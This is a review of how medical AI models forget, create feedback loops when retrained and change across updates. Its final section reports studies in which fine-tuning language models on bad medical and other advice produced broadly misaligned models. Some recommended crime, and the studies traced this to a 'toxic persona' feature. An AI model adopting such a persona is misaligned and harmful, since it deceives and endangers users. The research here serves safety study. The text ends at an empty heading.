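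EWC has to store an old value and an importance score for each parameter. The original version keeps a separate set of scores for every past task, while Chaudhry and colleagues replace these with one running average. They also point out that once a model fits its training cases well, the gradients are close to zero, so the importance scores can be too small to protect anything.

A penalty can also apply to the model's outputs. In "learning without forgetting", the maker trains the updated model to answer the new cases much as the old model would. *Continual Learning in Medical Imaging* (Qazi, Hashmi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 67 papers, cites a chest X-ray study in which this method outperformed EWC.

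### Adapters and separate parameters

An adapter is a small set of new parameters added to a large model whose own parameters stay frozen. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the maker adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large one. For a 768-by-768 matrix, which has 589,824 parameters, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has only 12,288. The adapter takes little compute to train and little space to store, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

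Adapters alone do not prevent forgetting. If successive updates all train the same adapter, each can overwrite what the model learned from the previous one. To protect the old parameters completely, the maker must train a separate adapter for each task and freeze it afterwards. The number of parameters then grows with every task, and earlier tasks cannot benefit from training on later ones.

The software also has to choose which adapter to use. This is easy if one adapter is for ultrasound images and another is for X-rays. It is harder if the adapters correspond to periods of drift, because a patient's record doesn't show which period's patterns fit that patient best.

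### Ten biomedical datasets in eight orders

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these remedies on medical text in *MedCL-Bench*. They trained T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters, on ten public datasets, one after another. The tasks included answering research questions, checking health claims, identifying drug interactions and sorting COVID-19 papers by topic. Each dataset supplied at most 1,000 training examples and 500 test examples. The team tested 11 training methods and eight orderings of the datasets.

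The table gives results for eight of the methods, averaged over the eight orders. Accuracy is the average across all ten datasets at the end of the sequence. The published results don't include backward transfer for the separate adapters or joint training.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Range across orders | Mean backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 28.5% | 19.4–36.2% | −46.1 points |
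| One low-rank adapter method (O-LoRA) | 42.1% | 35.1–47.6% | −34.4 points |
| EWC | 48.1% | 41.3–56.2% | −26.3 points |
| Equal penalty on all parameters | 59.1% | 51.9–69.9% | −16.6 points |
| Replay | 60.3% | 58.1–63.6% | −10.7 points |
| GEM | 70.9% | 66.8–73.7% | −4.3 points |
| Separate adapters | 72.5% | 72.0–73.3% | – |
| Joint training on all ten datasets | 76.1% | 75.2–77.0% | – |

Separate adapters came within four points of joint training and were hardly affected by the order. The equal penalty beat EWC in all eight orders, whereas Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the opposite. Importance scores close to zero or a poor choice of λ could explain this. Either way, EWC's success on scrambled digits is not a good reason to trust it with a medical language model.

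Replay might have done better if the team had stored more than five cases per task. Even with so few, it took roughly four to nine times as much computing as plain fine-tuning across the models tested, while joint training took about twice as much as plain fine-tuning on T5-base. Repeating joint training after every new dataset would take far more computing than that, but if a maker has all the data and needs only one final model, replay may not save any.

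The ranking also depended on the model. In a smaller test with one order, GEM's accuracy fell from 69% on T5-base to 38% on a Qwen language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and reached only 56% on one with 4 billion. On the smaller Qwen model, the accuracy of separate adapters fell from 68% to 60%, while that of plain fine-tuning rose from 23% to 41%. Zeng and colleagues did not test larger models or measure calibration.

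Forgetting was worst on sorting papers by topic, which may be partly due to the scoring. A paper can have several topics, and an answer counted as correct only if the model named exactly the right set, so forgetting one topic made the whole answer wrong. The sequence is also harsher than most clinical updates, because each new dataset brought a different task. The sepsis model, which had the same task at every hospital, forgot much less.

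### A repaired penalty for medical images

*CADRE* (Jha, Singh and Chudal, 2026) traces part of EWC's unreliability to the scale of its importance scores. The scores depend on gradient size, so a difficult task can produce much larger scores than an easy one. The scores also add up as the model learns more tasks. A value of λ that suits one order of tasks can therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

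CADRE rescales each task's importance scores so that they sum to 1. It keeps at most 90% of the running total when it adds the next task, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. It also recalculates λ at every step so that the penalty normally equals 30% of the current task's loss. A second penalty keeps the model's internal representation of 64 fixed images close to the original model's. For testing, CADRE uses a running average of the parameters instead of their latest values.

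The team applied this to BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, using one shared LoRA adapter with 0.23% of the model's parameters. The model learned to classify breast tissue slides, breast ultrasound images and chest X-rays in turn, with 600 images of each type. The team tested two orders, with three random repetitions of each.

| Method | Forgetting | Accuracy | p-value for forgetting, against CADRE |
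|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 0.084 | 0.746 | 0.002 |
| LoRA with EWC | 0.081 | 0.756 | 0.072 |
| LoRA with the second penalty | 0.075 | 0.754 | 0.023 |
| CADRE | 0.011 | 0.775 | – |

AUROC ranged only from 0.813 to 0.821 across these methods, so comparing them on AUROC alone would have missed the difference in forgetting. It is still unclear whether CADRE forgets less than its closest rival, LoRA with EWC, whose forgetting varied so much that six runs could not rule out chance. A separate experiment gives indirect evidence that it does. When the team replaced CADRE's penalty with the original EWC penalty and kept everything else the same, forgetting rose from 0.009 to 0.038 (p = 0.035). Removing the parameter averaging also raised it, to 0.025, so the new penalty is not the only reason CADRE forgets less.

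Each type had only about 90 test images, so forgetting of 0.011 corresponds to roughly one image and 0.075 to roughly seven. In one of the orders, accuracy on chest X-rays was only about 0.58, and guessing would give 0.5, so the model had little ability to forget. The ultrasound and X-ray files did not identify patients, so the same person may appear in both the training and test data. The team tested only two of the six possible orders and did not compare CADRE with separate adapters.

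### Stability and fairness after retraining

A model can keep its accuracy across an update while its predictions for individual patients change. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) simulates such updates with glucose-sensor data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The researchers used a logistic regression model to predict which weeks would have more than three episodes of severe high blood glucose. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four strategies: no retraining, retraining on the latest batch only, retraining on all past data, and retraining on a random sample of past data about the size of one batch.

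The last two strategies reached an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the others. The random sample was no larger than a typical latest batch, so its advantage came from including a range of past patients, as replay does. Retraining on all past data gave the most consistent predictions when the team repeated training on resampled data.

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest batch of data consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their averages show this for age and not for sex. The average difference in sensitivity between younger and older participants was 0.17 with the latest batch, 0.12 with all past data and 0.16 without retraining. Between boys and girls, it was 0.13, 0.16 and 0.21, respectively.

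Up to 7% of predictions flipped between consecutive model versions, from high risk to low or the reverse. The team called a patient's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older patients and 1.3% of younger ones. The overall AUROC did not show these differences.

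The team then let the model abstain, leaving the case to a clinician instead of making a prediction. It abstained when a week's data were too far, on average, from the most similar weeks in the training set, and the team capped abstentions at, for example, 5%. In one dataset, abstaining slightly improved the AUROC and narrowed the gaps between income groups. In another, it barely changed the AUROC and widened the sensitivity gap between age groups.

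The model also abstained unequally, withholding more than 10% of predictions for 8.4% of lower-income patients and 5.3% of higher-income patients. The paper also lists boys among the most affected groups, but its table shows a higher rate for girls (6.8%, compared with 5.9% for boys).

This kind of abstention detects unfamiliar cases, which are not necessarily the ones a model has forgotten how to assess. If the maker measures distance from all the data the model was trained on, a patient of an old type will count as familiar even after the model has lost the ability to assess such patients. Measuring distance from only the latest training data would catch more of these cases but also withhold many predictions that are still sound.

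### Certifying a region of parameters

Replay, penalties and a shared adapter make forgetting less likely but set no limit on it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a limit before the update takes place. They look for a "locally invariant domain", a connected region T of possible parameter values that contains the current ones and meets this condition:

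for every θ′ in T, the average of φ(θ′, x, y) over the old task's population ≤ δ

φ is a measure of error on a case with input x and correct answer y, and δ is the largest average error the maker will accept. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.2 means at least 80% accuracy. Any update that stays inside T meets the requirement, whatever data or training method produced it.

In practice the team looks for a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. For example, a model might calculate wx + b and flag patients who score above 1. If w can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from −0.1 to 0.1, a patient with x = 2 will score between 1.5 and 2.5, so every model in the box flags that patient. In a larger network, the program calculates such ranges layer by layer and counts a case as correct only if the right answer scores highest even with the worst combination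 of parameter values. An optimiser enlarges the box as far as the accuracy requirement allows.

The maker then trains on the new data and moves any parameter that leaves the box back to the nearest limit, a step called projection. For example, if training pushes w to 1.5 and its upper limit is 1.2, projection returns it to 1.2. With several old tasks, the parameters have to stay where all the boxes overlap.

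The accuracy requirement applies to a whole population, but the maker has only a sample, so the certificate needs a safety margin. If the error measure lies between 0 and 1 and the maker accepts a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong, the margin for N test cases is √(ln 20 / (2N)). That is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 12.2 points with 100. With 100 cases of a rare condition, the maker could certify 80% accuracy only if the worst model in the box got at least 92.2% of them right.

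The team tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, pairs of everyday objects, hate speech and the sentiment of texts in several languages. It generally performed about as well as existing methods. It also guaranteed a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks, though this minimum was lower than the accuracy achieved. Training on two handwritten-digit tasks took 43 seconds with the method, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

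A certified model may still fail to learn a new task. In one digit experiment, accuracy on the second task was 0.20 with the basic method. It rose to 0.73 when the team used sample data from the second task to choose which parameters to leave free. A hospital cannot always obtain such data in advance.

None of these benchmarks is medical. For the object images, the team certified only the classifier at the end of the network, and for the language tasks only a single layer on top of a frozen language model. The calculated ranges widen from layer to layer, so the early layers of a deep network can hardly change. A hospital would also want guarantees for sensitivity, calibration and particular groups of patients, each with enough test cases of its own. An update can meet a guarantee of average accuracy and still change which patients the model gets wrong. The guarantee also assumes that future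 patients resemble the test cases, so drift can invalidate it.

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) studied models closer to full-scale language models. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA and tried to limit the probability of losing each of 64 protected facts. Before the run, they made small changes to the parameters and measured the effect on the model's preference for the correct answer. These measurements predicted the effects of other small changes almost perfectly, but they failed to predict forgetting because it involved much larger changes.

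A more cautious bound held in every condition tested. It covers only facts for which the model's sensitivity to parameter changes shifts little during training relative to how far the fact is from being forgotten. Most runs lasted 40 steps, and the computation needed for the measurements grows rapidly with run length. The measurements also depend on a simple form of gradient descent. With Adam, a widely used alternative, the approximation broke down after about ten steps. CADRE's training used a variant of Adam, so the bound would not apply to it.

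## How a model's effect on care distorts the data it learns from

Replay and penalties help a model keep what it learned from old data, but they don't help if the new data are misleading. A useful risk score leads doctors to treat the patients it flags. Some of these patients recover because of the treatment, so the hospital's records show high-risk patients doing well. A new version trained on those records will underestimate the risk. This is a feedback loop, in which a model changes care and so alters the data used to train the next version. Retraining is a standard remedy for drift from outside causes, but it can do harm when the model caused the drift.

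### An alert that stops because it worked

Suppose a model predicts death in hospital and alerts doctors whenever a patient's risk is above 30%. It gives 1,000 similar patients a risk of 40%, which is correct, since 400 of them would die without treatment. The doctors respond by treating all 1,000, and only 200 die.

The maker then retrains the model. In the new records, 20% of such patients died, so version 2 predicts a risk of 20%, which is below the alert line. The alerts stop, the next 1,000 patients go untreated, and 400 die. Version 3, trained on those records, predicts 40% again.

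| Version | Predicted risk | Alerts | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 |

On average, 300 patients die under each version, compared with 200 if the maker had kept version 1. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because version 2 already fits its training records perfectly. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem either. On held-out records from the same data, version 2 would look well calibrated, and version 1 would seem to overestimate the risk twofold.

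### Why the retrained model is biased

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, trace the error to a difference in what the two versions estimate. For a patient with inputs X, where Y = 1 means death:

version 1 estimates P(Y = 1 | X)

version 2 estimates P(Y = 1 | X, do[ρ₀(X)])

Here ρ₀(X) is version 1's score, and "do" means the hospital calculates the score and shows it to people who can act on it. Version 2's figure of 20% is correct as long as version 1 keeps sending alerts, but becomes wrong when version 2 replaces it, because the low death rate depended on version 1's alerts.

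The bias can also affect a single input. Suppose a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take flagged patients off it. The records show that these patients were on the drug when the model scored them and that few needed admission, so a retrained model will underestimate the drug's danger. Retraining does not cause this bias if nobody acts on the score, for example because doctors use it only to discuss a patient's prognosis.

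Doctors often adjust treatment by degrees instead of starting it at a fixed line. Let z be the predicted risk and h(z) the death rate when doctors act on that prediction. If each new version fits its data perfectly, retraining replaces z with h(z). Take this response:

h(z) = 0.40 − 0.5z

Successive versions predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and settle near 26.7%. If doctors respond twice as strongly, so that h(z) = 0.40 − z, the predictions alternate between 40% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove that, in general, predictions can converge if the response is gentle enough, but end up alternating between two values if the slope of h is −1 or steeper at the value that retraining would leave unchanged.

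Convergence is not necessarily good for patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk, the model can settle on a prediction of 30%. The patient gets a milder treatment and has a 30% risk, as predicted, although full treatment would have reduced it to 10%.

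### Performative prediction, defined

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the formal theory. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces this with a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people use a model with parameters θ. If Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data from D, then:

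performative risk of θ = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that the current model produces:

θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ

The maker only has data produced under the model now in use, so retraining is a search for a stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data produced under a stable model give the maker no reason to change it, even if a better one exists.

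Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here, ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters, β limits how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to such a shift, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. A hard alert threshold of 30% can violate the condition, because a tiny change in a prediction, from 30.1% to 29.9%, switches treatment off.

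*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that penalising large predictions can make retraining converge even when the model's influence is strong. In the alternating example, a penalty of strength 0.5 changes the update to (0.40 − z)/1.5, where z is the current prediction, and the predictions settle at 16%. If the feedback is equally strong for every patient, the model still ranks patients correctly. That may be enough for recommending videos, one of Hardt's examples, but a hospital with a 30% alert threshold would miss these patients, whose untreated risk is 40%.

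Low performative risk is also a poor goal for medicine. A model can achieve it by fitting the data well or by steering people toward outcomes that are easier to predict. If doctors withhold treatment from patients the model predicts will die, those deaths become easier to predict.

### Simulated losses in intensive care

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much accuracy hospital models could lose. The team simulated the use of two models, one predicting death and the other acute kidney injury, on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked, and measured specificity with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

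- In the first scenario, doctors used the mortality model and the team then retrained it once. The new version lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- In the second, doctors used the kidney model before the team built a mortality model. The mortality model lost 8% to 15%.
- In the third, doctors used both models at once. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

For example, if a model's specificity starts at 60%, losing 39% of that would leave it at about 37%, and false alarms would rise from 400 to about 630 per 1,000 survivors.

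The third scenario involved no retraining. Locking every model therefore does not protect a hospital that uses several, because treatment prompted by one model changes the outcomes that another predicts.

The losses vary widely because they depend on doctors' adherence and on the treatment's effect, which hospitals rarely know in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that works in every setting. They advise developers to simulate the planned updates at each site before introducing a model there, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about what doctors will do.

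### When a model stays accurate and patients do worse

In these examples the prediction prompts treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a model whose prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

Retraining can reinforce such a prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's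 data will never show it.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the harm can occur without any retraining. They call a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if its use makes a group of patients worse off while its AUROC stays the same or rises. In their example, a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer decides to reserve it for patients with the best predicted survival. A model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would have benefited.

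Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with it and 30 without it. When the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the change, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes differ more.

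The reverse can happen when doctors treat high-risk patients who previously went untreated. If the treatment works, their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients and the AUROC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then withdraw it, even though the AUROC fell because patients did better. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the poor results of a widely used commercial sepsis model in an outside test, but they offer no evidence that it does.

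Their analysis shows how to interpret a change in AUROC if the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one:

| The hospital now treats | Before the model, it treated | A rise in AUROC means | A fall in AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
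| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no input and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospital models meet these conditions, so the table is more useful for showing why accuracy can mislead than for judging whether a particular model has helped.

In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% now survive. This loss of calibration is a warning that the model has made care worse. Recalibrating the model would correct the prediction and remove the warning, but the hospital would still be withholding a useful treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no useful difference, because doctors either treat the same patients as before or have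 changed treatment only where it has no effect.

Hospitals therefore need to track treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead if other things changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster-randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen clinicians access to the model. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials isolate the model's effect but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

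### Hold-out groups

To create a hold-out group, the hospital randomly selects some patients and does not calculate a score for them. Their doctors treat them as usual, and the maker trains the next version only on their records. These records show the risk without the model's influence, which is the risk the first version estimated.

In the earlier example, 1,000 patients have an untreated risk of 40%. We assume that patients without an alert get no treatment. If the hospital withholds alerts from 100 of the 1,000, about 40 of those die, along with 180 of the other 900. That makes 220 deaths, 20 more than if everyone had an alert. But the new version will predict about 40%, so the alerts continue and the hospital avoids the average of 300 deaths under ordinary retraining.

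Holding out fewer patients causes fewer deaths directly but gives a less reliable estimate. With 25 held out, five extra patients die, but there is about a 15% chance that seven or fewer of the 25 die. The estimated risk would then fall below 30%, and the alerts would stop for the next 1,000 patients. With 100 held out, the chance of an estimate below 30% is under 2%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen hold-out group size, the total cost grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients in the population. With eight times as many patients, the total cost is only four times as high, so the cost per patient halves. If a score remains biased, the total cost grows in proportion to N. The proof assumes that the true risks drift over time, so the score needs updating, and that a more accurate score leads to better care. If the risks don't drift, keeping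 the first version has a lower total cost than using any hold-out group.

The team applied its method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. A score retrained on all patients could underestimate the risk for the women who had needed aspirin. Women in a hold-out group would have no score calculated at their first scan, so doctors would decide about aspirin without one.

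### Is it ethical to withhold the score?

The objection to hold-out groups is that doctors should use any information that helps the patient in front of them. Randomised trials are usually defended on the grounds that the medical community is uncertain which treatment is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that this defence does not apply to hold-out groups, because a hospital that uses one already believes that the score helps. Patients may also reasonably expect a score that the hospital could easily calculate, and a doctor who doesn't tell them it is missing is not being fully open with them.

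Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that in many circumstances it is unethical *not* to have a hold-out group. A hold-out group confines the harm to its members, whereas a biased update or an outdated model exposes the whole population to inaccurate scores.

Asking for consent would meet part of the objection but reintroduce bias, because volunteers differ from other patients. Chislett and colleagues also consider holding out whole hospitals or regions chosen at random. Care would then be the same within each place but differ between places, and a few hospitals may not represent the country.

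Chislett and colleagues judge whether a hold-out group, whose scores are withheld, is ethical by how soon and how badly a missing score could hurt someone. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of emergency admission over the next year. General practitioners weigh it alongside much other information, so withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic sepsis model updates its predictions every 15 minutes for patients who may need life-saving treatment at once. Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out group there a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

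This leaves hold-out groups least acceptable where they may be most needed. An urgent alert that saves many lives also distorts the records most.

The argument for a hold-out group is also weaker if the model does not need an update. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that SPARRA version 3 ran unchanged from 2013 to 2023. Version 4 was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see version 3's scores, so those records may contain its effects. A model trained once on data up to May 2014 did not perform significantly worse when tested on later dates up to May 2017. Scotland's public health agency also planned to run version 4 without repeated updates. It would be hard to justify withholding such a stable score from a hold-out group every year.

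### Recording what doctors did, and modelling it

A hospital could instead give everyone a score and record each alert and the action that followed. Vaid and colleagues conclude that such records may be necessary to keep prediction models viable. The records can also help explain an apparent decline in a model's performance. If doctors usually follow the model's advice and fewer patients die than it predicted, the treatment may be working.

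Records alone cannot show what would have happened without treatment. If doctors treated all 1,000 flagged patients, there are no untreated patients to compare them with. Suppose instead that they treated 700 and left the 300 who looked least ill untreated, and 75 of those 300 died. A model trained only on the untreated patients would estimate a risk of 25% and stop issuing alerts, even though the risk without treatment for the whole group is still 40%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore warn against using untreated patients as a substitute for a random hold-out group.

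Causal models try to correct for such differences. Prediction under intervention estimates a patient's risk separately for each treatment option:

risk without treatment = P(Y = 1 | X, do[no treatment])

risk with treatment = P(Y = 1 | X, do[treatment])

One method gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. If only one in ten very ill patients went untreated, each untreated patient counts ten times in the estimate of untreated risk. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors noticed that a patient looked unwell but did not write it down, the estimate can be wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues consider data from randomised trials the best source for these models.

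Causal models are better suited to treatment decisions because they estimate the benefit of treatment as well as the risk. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would show a gain of 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones, so the hospital would treat the patients who benefit. But Chislett and colleagues doubt that health systems record enough information to make causal models a general solution. For example, a surgeon may not know how much a risk score influenced a decision to operate.

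Hardt shows that, if the response is linear, a maker can work out the untreated risk from three successive versions. In the example that began with predictions of 40%, 20% and 30%, the prediction falls by 20 points and then rises by 10, so the second change is −0.5 times the first. The untreated risk is then 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 40%. The calculation fails if the patients or the doctors' responses change between versions. It also requires the hospital to use the biased second version to obtain the data for the third.

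### Randomising the predictions

A maker may want to know before deployment whether predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a randomised test. A coin toss decides whether the prediction shown for each case is 0 or 1, and the test compares how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. Comparing a real model's high-risk and low-risk groups would not work, because those patients already differ.

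If the outcome rates are a and b, the estimated number of cases needed in each group is:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The constant 3.841 is the cut-off for a chi-squared test at the 5% significance level. The formula gives 41 cases per group for rates of 40% and 20%, and about 4,570 for rates of 40% and 38%. These numbers are low for planning a study, because the expected difference only just reaches significance and the test will miss a real difference of that size about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many cases.

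The evidence for the method comes from simulated effects, some of them added to medical datasets, and from data from an online fashion shop. In the shop data, the "prediction" was the position of a recommended item on the page, and the outcome was a click. The full shop data showed an effect for men, but the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.

In a hospital, random predictions could be more dangerous than a hold-out group, because a doctor might be falsely reassured about a dying patient rather than simply having no score. For a score such as SPARRA, the researchers would also have to wait a year for the outcomes. If predictions help some patients and harm others equally, the overall rates can be the same, and the test will miss the effect. A positive result shows that feedback exists, but the maker still needs a hold-out group or a causal model to correct the next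 version.

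## How updates change medical systems built on language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Medical products use such models to summarise records, draft letters and answer patients' questions. The behaviour of these products is harder to keep steady than that of a risk score like eCART, which changes when its maker retrains it or moves a threshold. The products have more parts that can change, and the most important part, the foundation model, often belongs to another company.

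### Six layers that can change

NHS Safe Summarisation turns the notes in a patient's electronic record into a structured summary for a clinician. In February 2026 the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, used it as a test case in a workshop with people from industry, the health service, research and regulation. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views, which are not the agency's policy. It names the foundation model, the workflow rules, the information supplied to the model and the settings as layers that can change. A product can also have fine-tuned parameters and a memory that persists between sessions.

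| Layer | What it does in a summarising tool | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Writes the text | The supplier replaces it with a newer version |
| Fine-tuned parameters | Adapt the model to clinical notes | The maker trains on more recent notes |
| Prompt and workflow | Set the instructions and the order of steps | The maker adds "list allergies first" |
| Retrieved documents | Supply guidelines and other reference text | A hospital adds a local prescribing policy |
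| Stored memory | Carries information between sessions | The tool saves a doctor's preference for short summaries |
| Sampling settings | Control how much the text varies between runs | The maker allows less random variation |

A change in one layer can alter the effect of another. Suppose the old foundation model writes long summaries, so the maker adds an instruction to be brief. The supplier then releases a model that already writes briefly, and with the same instruction it shortens the summary so much that it omits a medicine. The new model may be better than the old one and the prompt is unchanged, so only a test of the whole product would find the fault. Similarly, a long policy document can leave no room for older notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

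Changing a model's settings can matter as much as replacing the model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models when it used more computation for each answer. A supplier cannot foresee every setting, tool and workflow that its customers will add, so its own pre-release tests will miss some of the effects. The paper also warns that a model that keeps learning in use could accidentally lose its safety training.

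The workshop's delegates thought that refined prompts and minor workflow adjustments were likely to be lower risk if the maker documented them and performance stayed within preset limits. They saw switching to another version of the foundation model as higher risk, and usually too large a change for a pre-approved plan. They thought adding trusted documents could improve the tool but would still need a structured evaluation. They did not think the importance of a change could be judged by its technical size alone.

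### Bad advice that changes unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well beyond the intended task. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

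Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried the same with bad advice in eight fields, including health (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer, and asked every copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

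Training on wrong advice in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, and training on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and a medical company's reviewers are also more likely to miss them. Mixed training data with 25% subtly wrong health answers was enough to cause mild misalignment. However, about 23% of the test questions were about health, so part of the health-trained model's score may reflect the bad advice it had learned to give. The models trained in other fields are better evidence that the effect spreads.

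Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in smaller open models, using training sets that included bad medical advice. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's team found 14-billion-parameter models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent, though the 40% figure is not specific to medical training. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers in 26.8% of 1,344 attempts at questions from outside its training domain. The rates for similar models trained on bad financial and sports advice were 34.5% and 27.3%.

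### A persona as the proposed cause

The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool splits a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. From 2.1 million features, the team selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them while the model was answering. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, which the team named the "toxic persona", normally becomes active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed such answers.

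The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning it on harmful medical advice may make that advice more probable by strengthening a character who would give it. That character would also lie, insult people and recommend crime, so these behaviours become more probable too.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening one brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

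These experiments show that such features can cause misalignment, but it is less certain whether training always works through them. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent that the training data imply, or to properties of the training process. These accounts are hard to test against one another because each rests on different models and data.

### How far retraining reverses it

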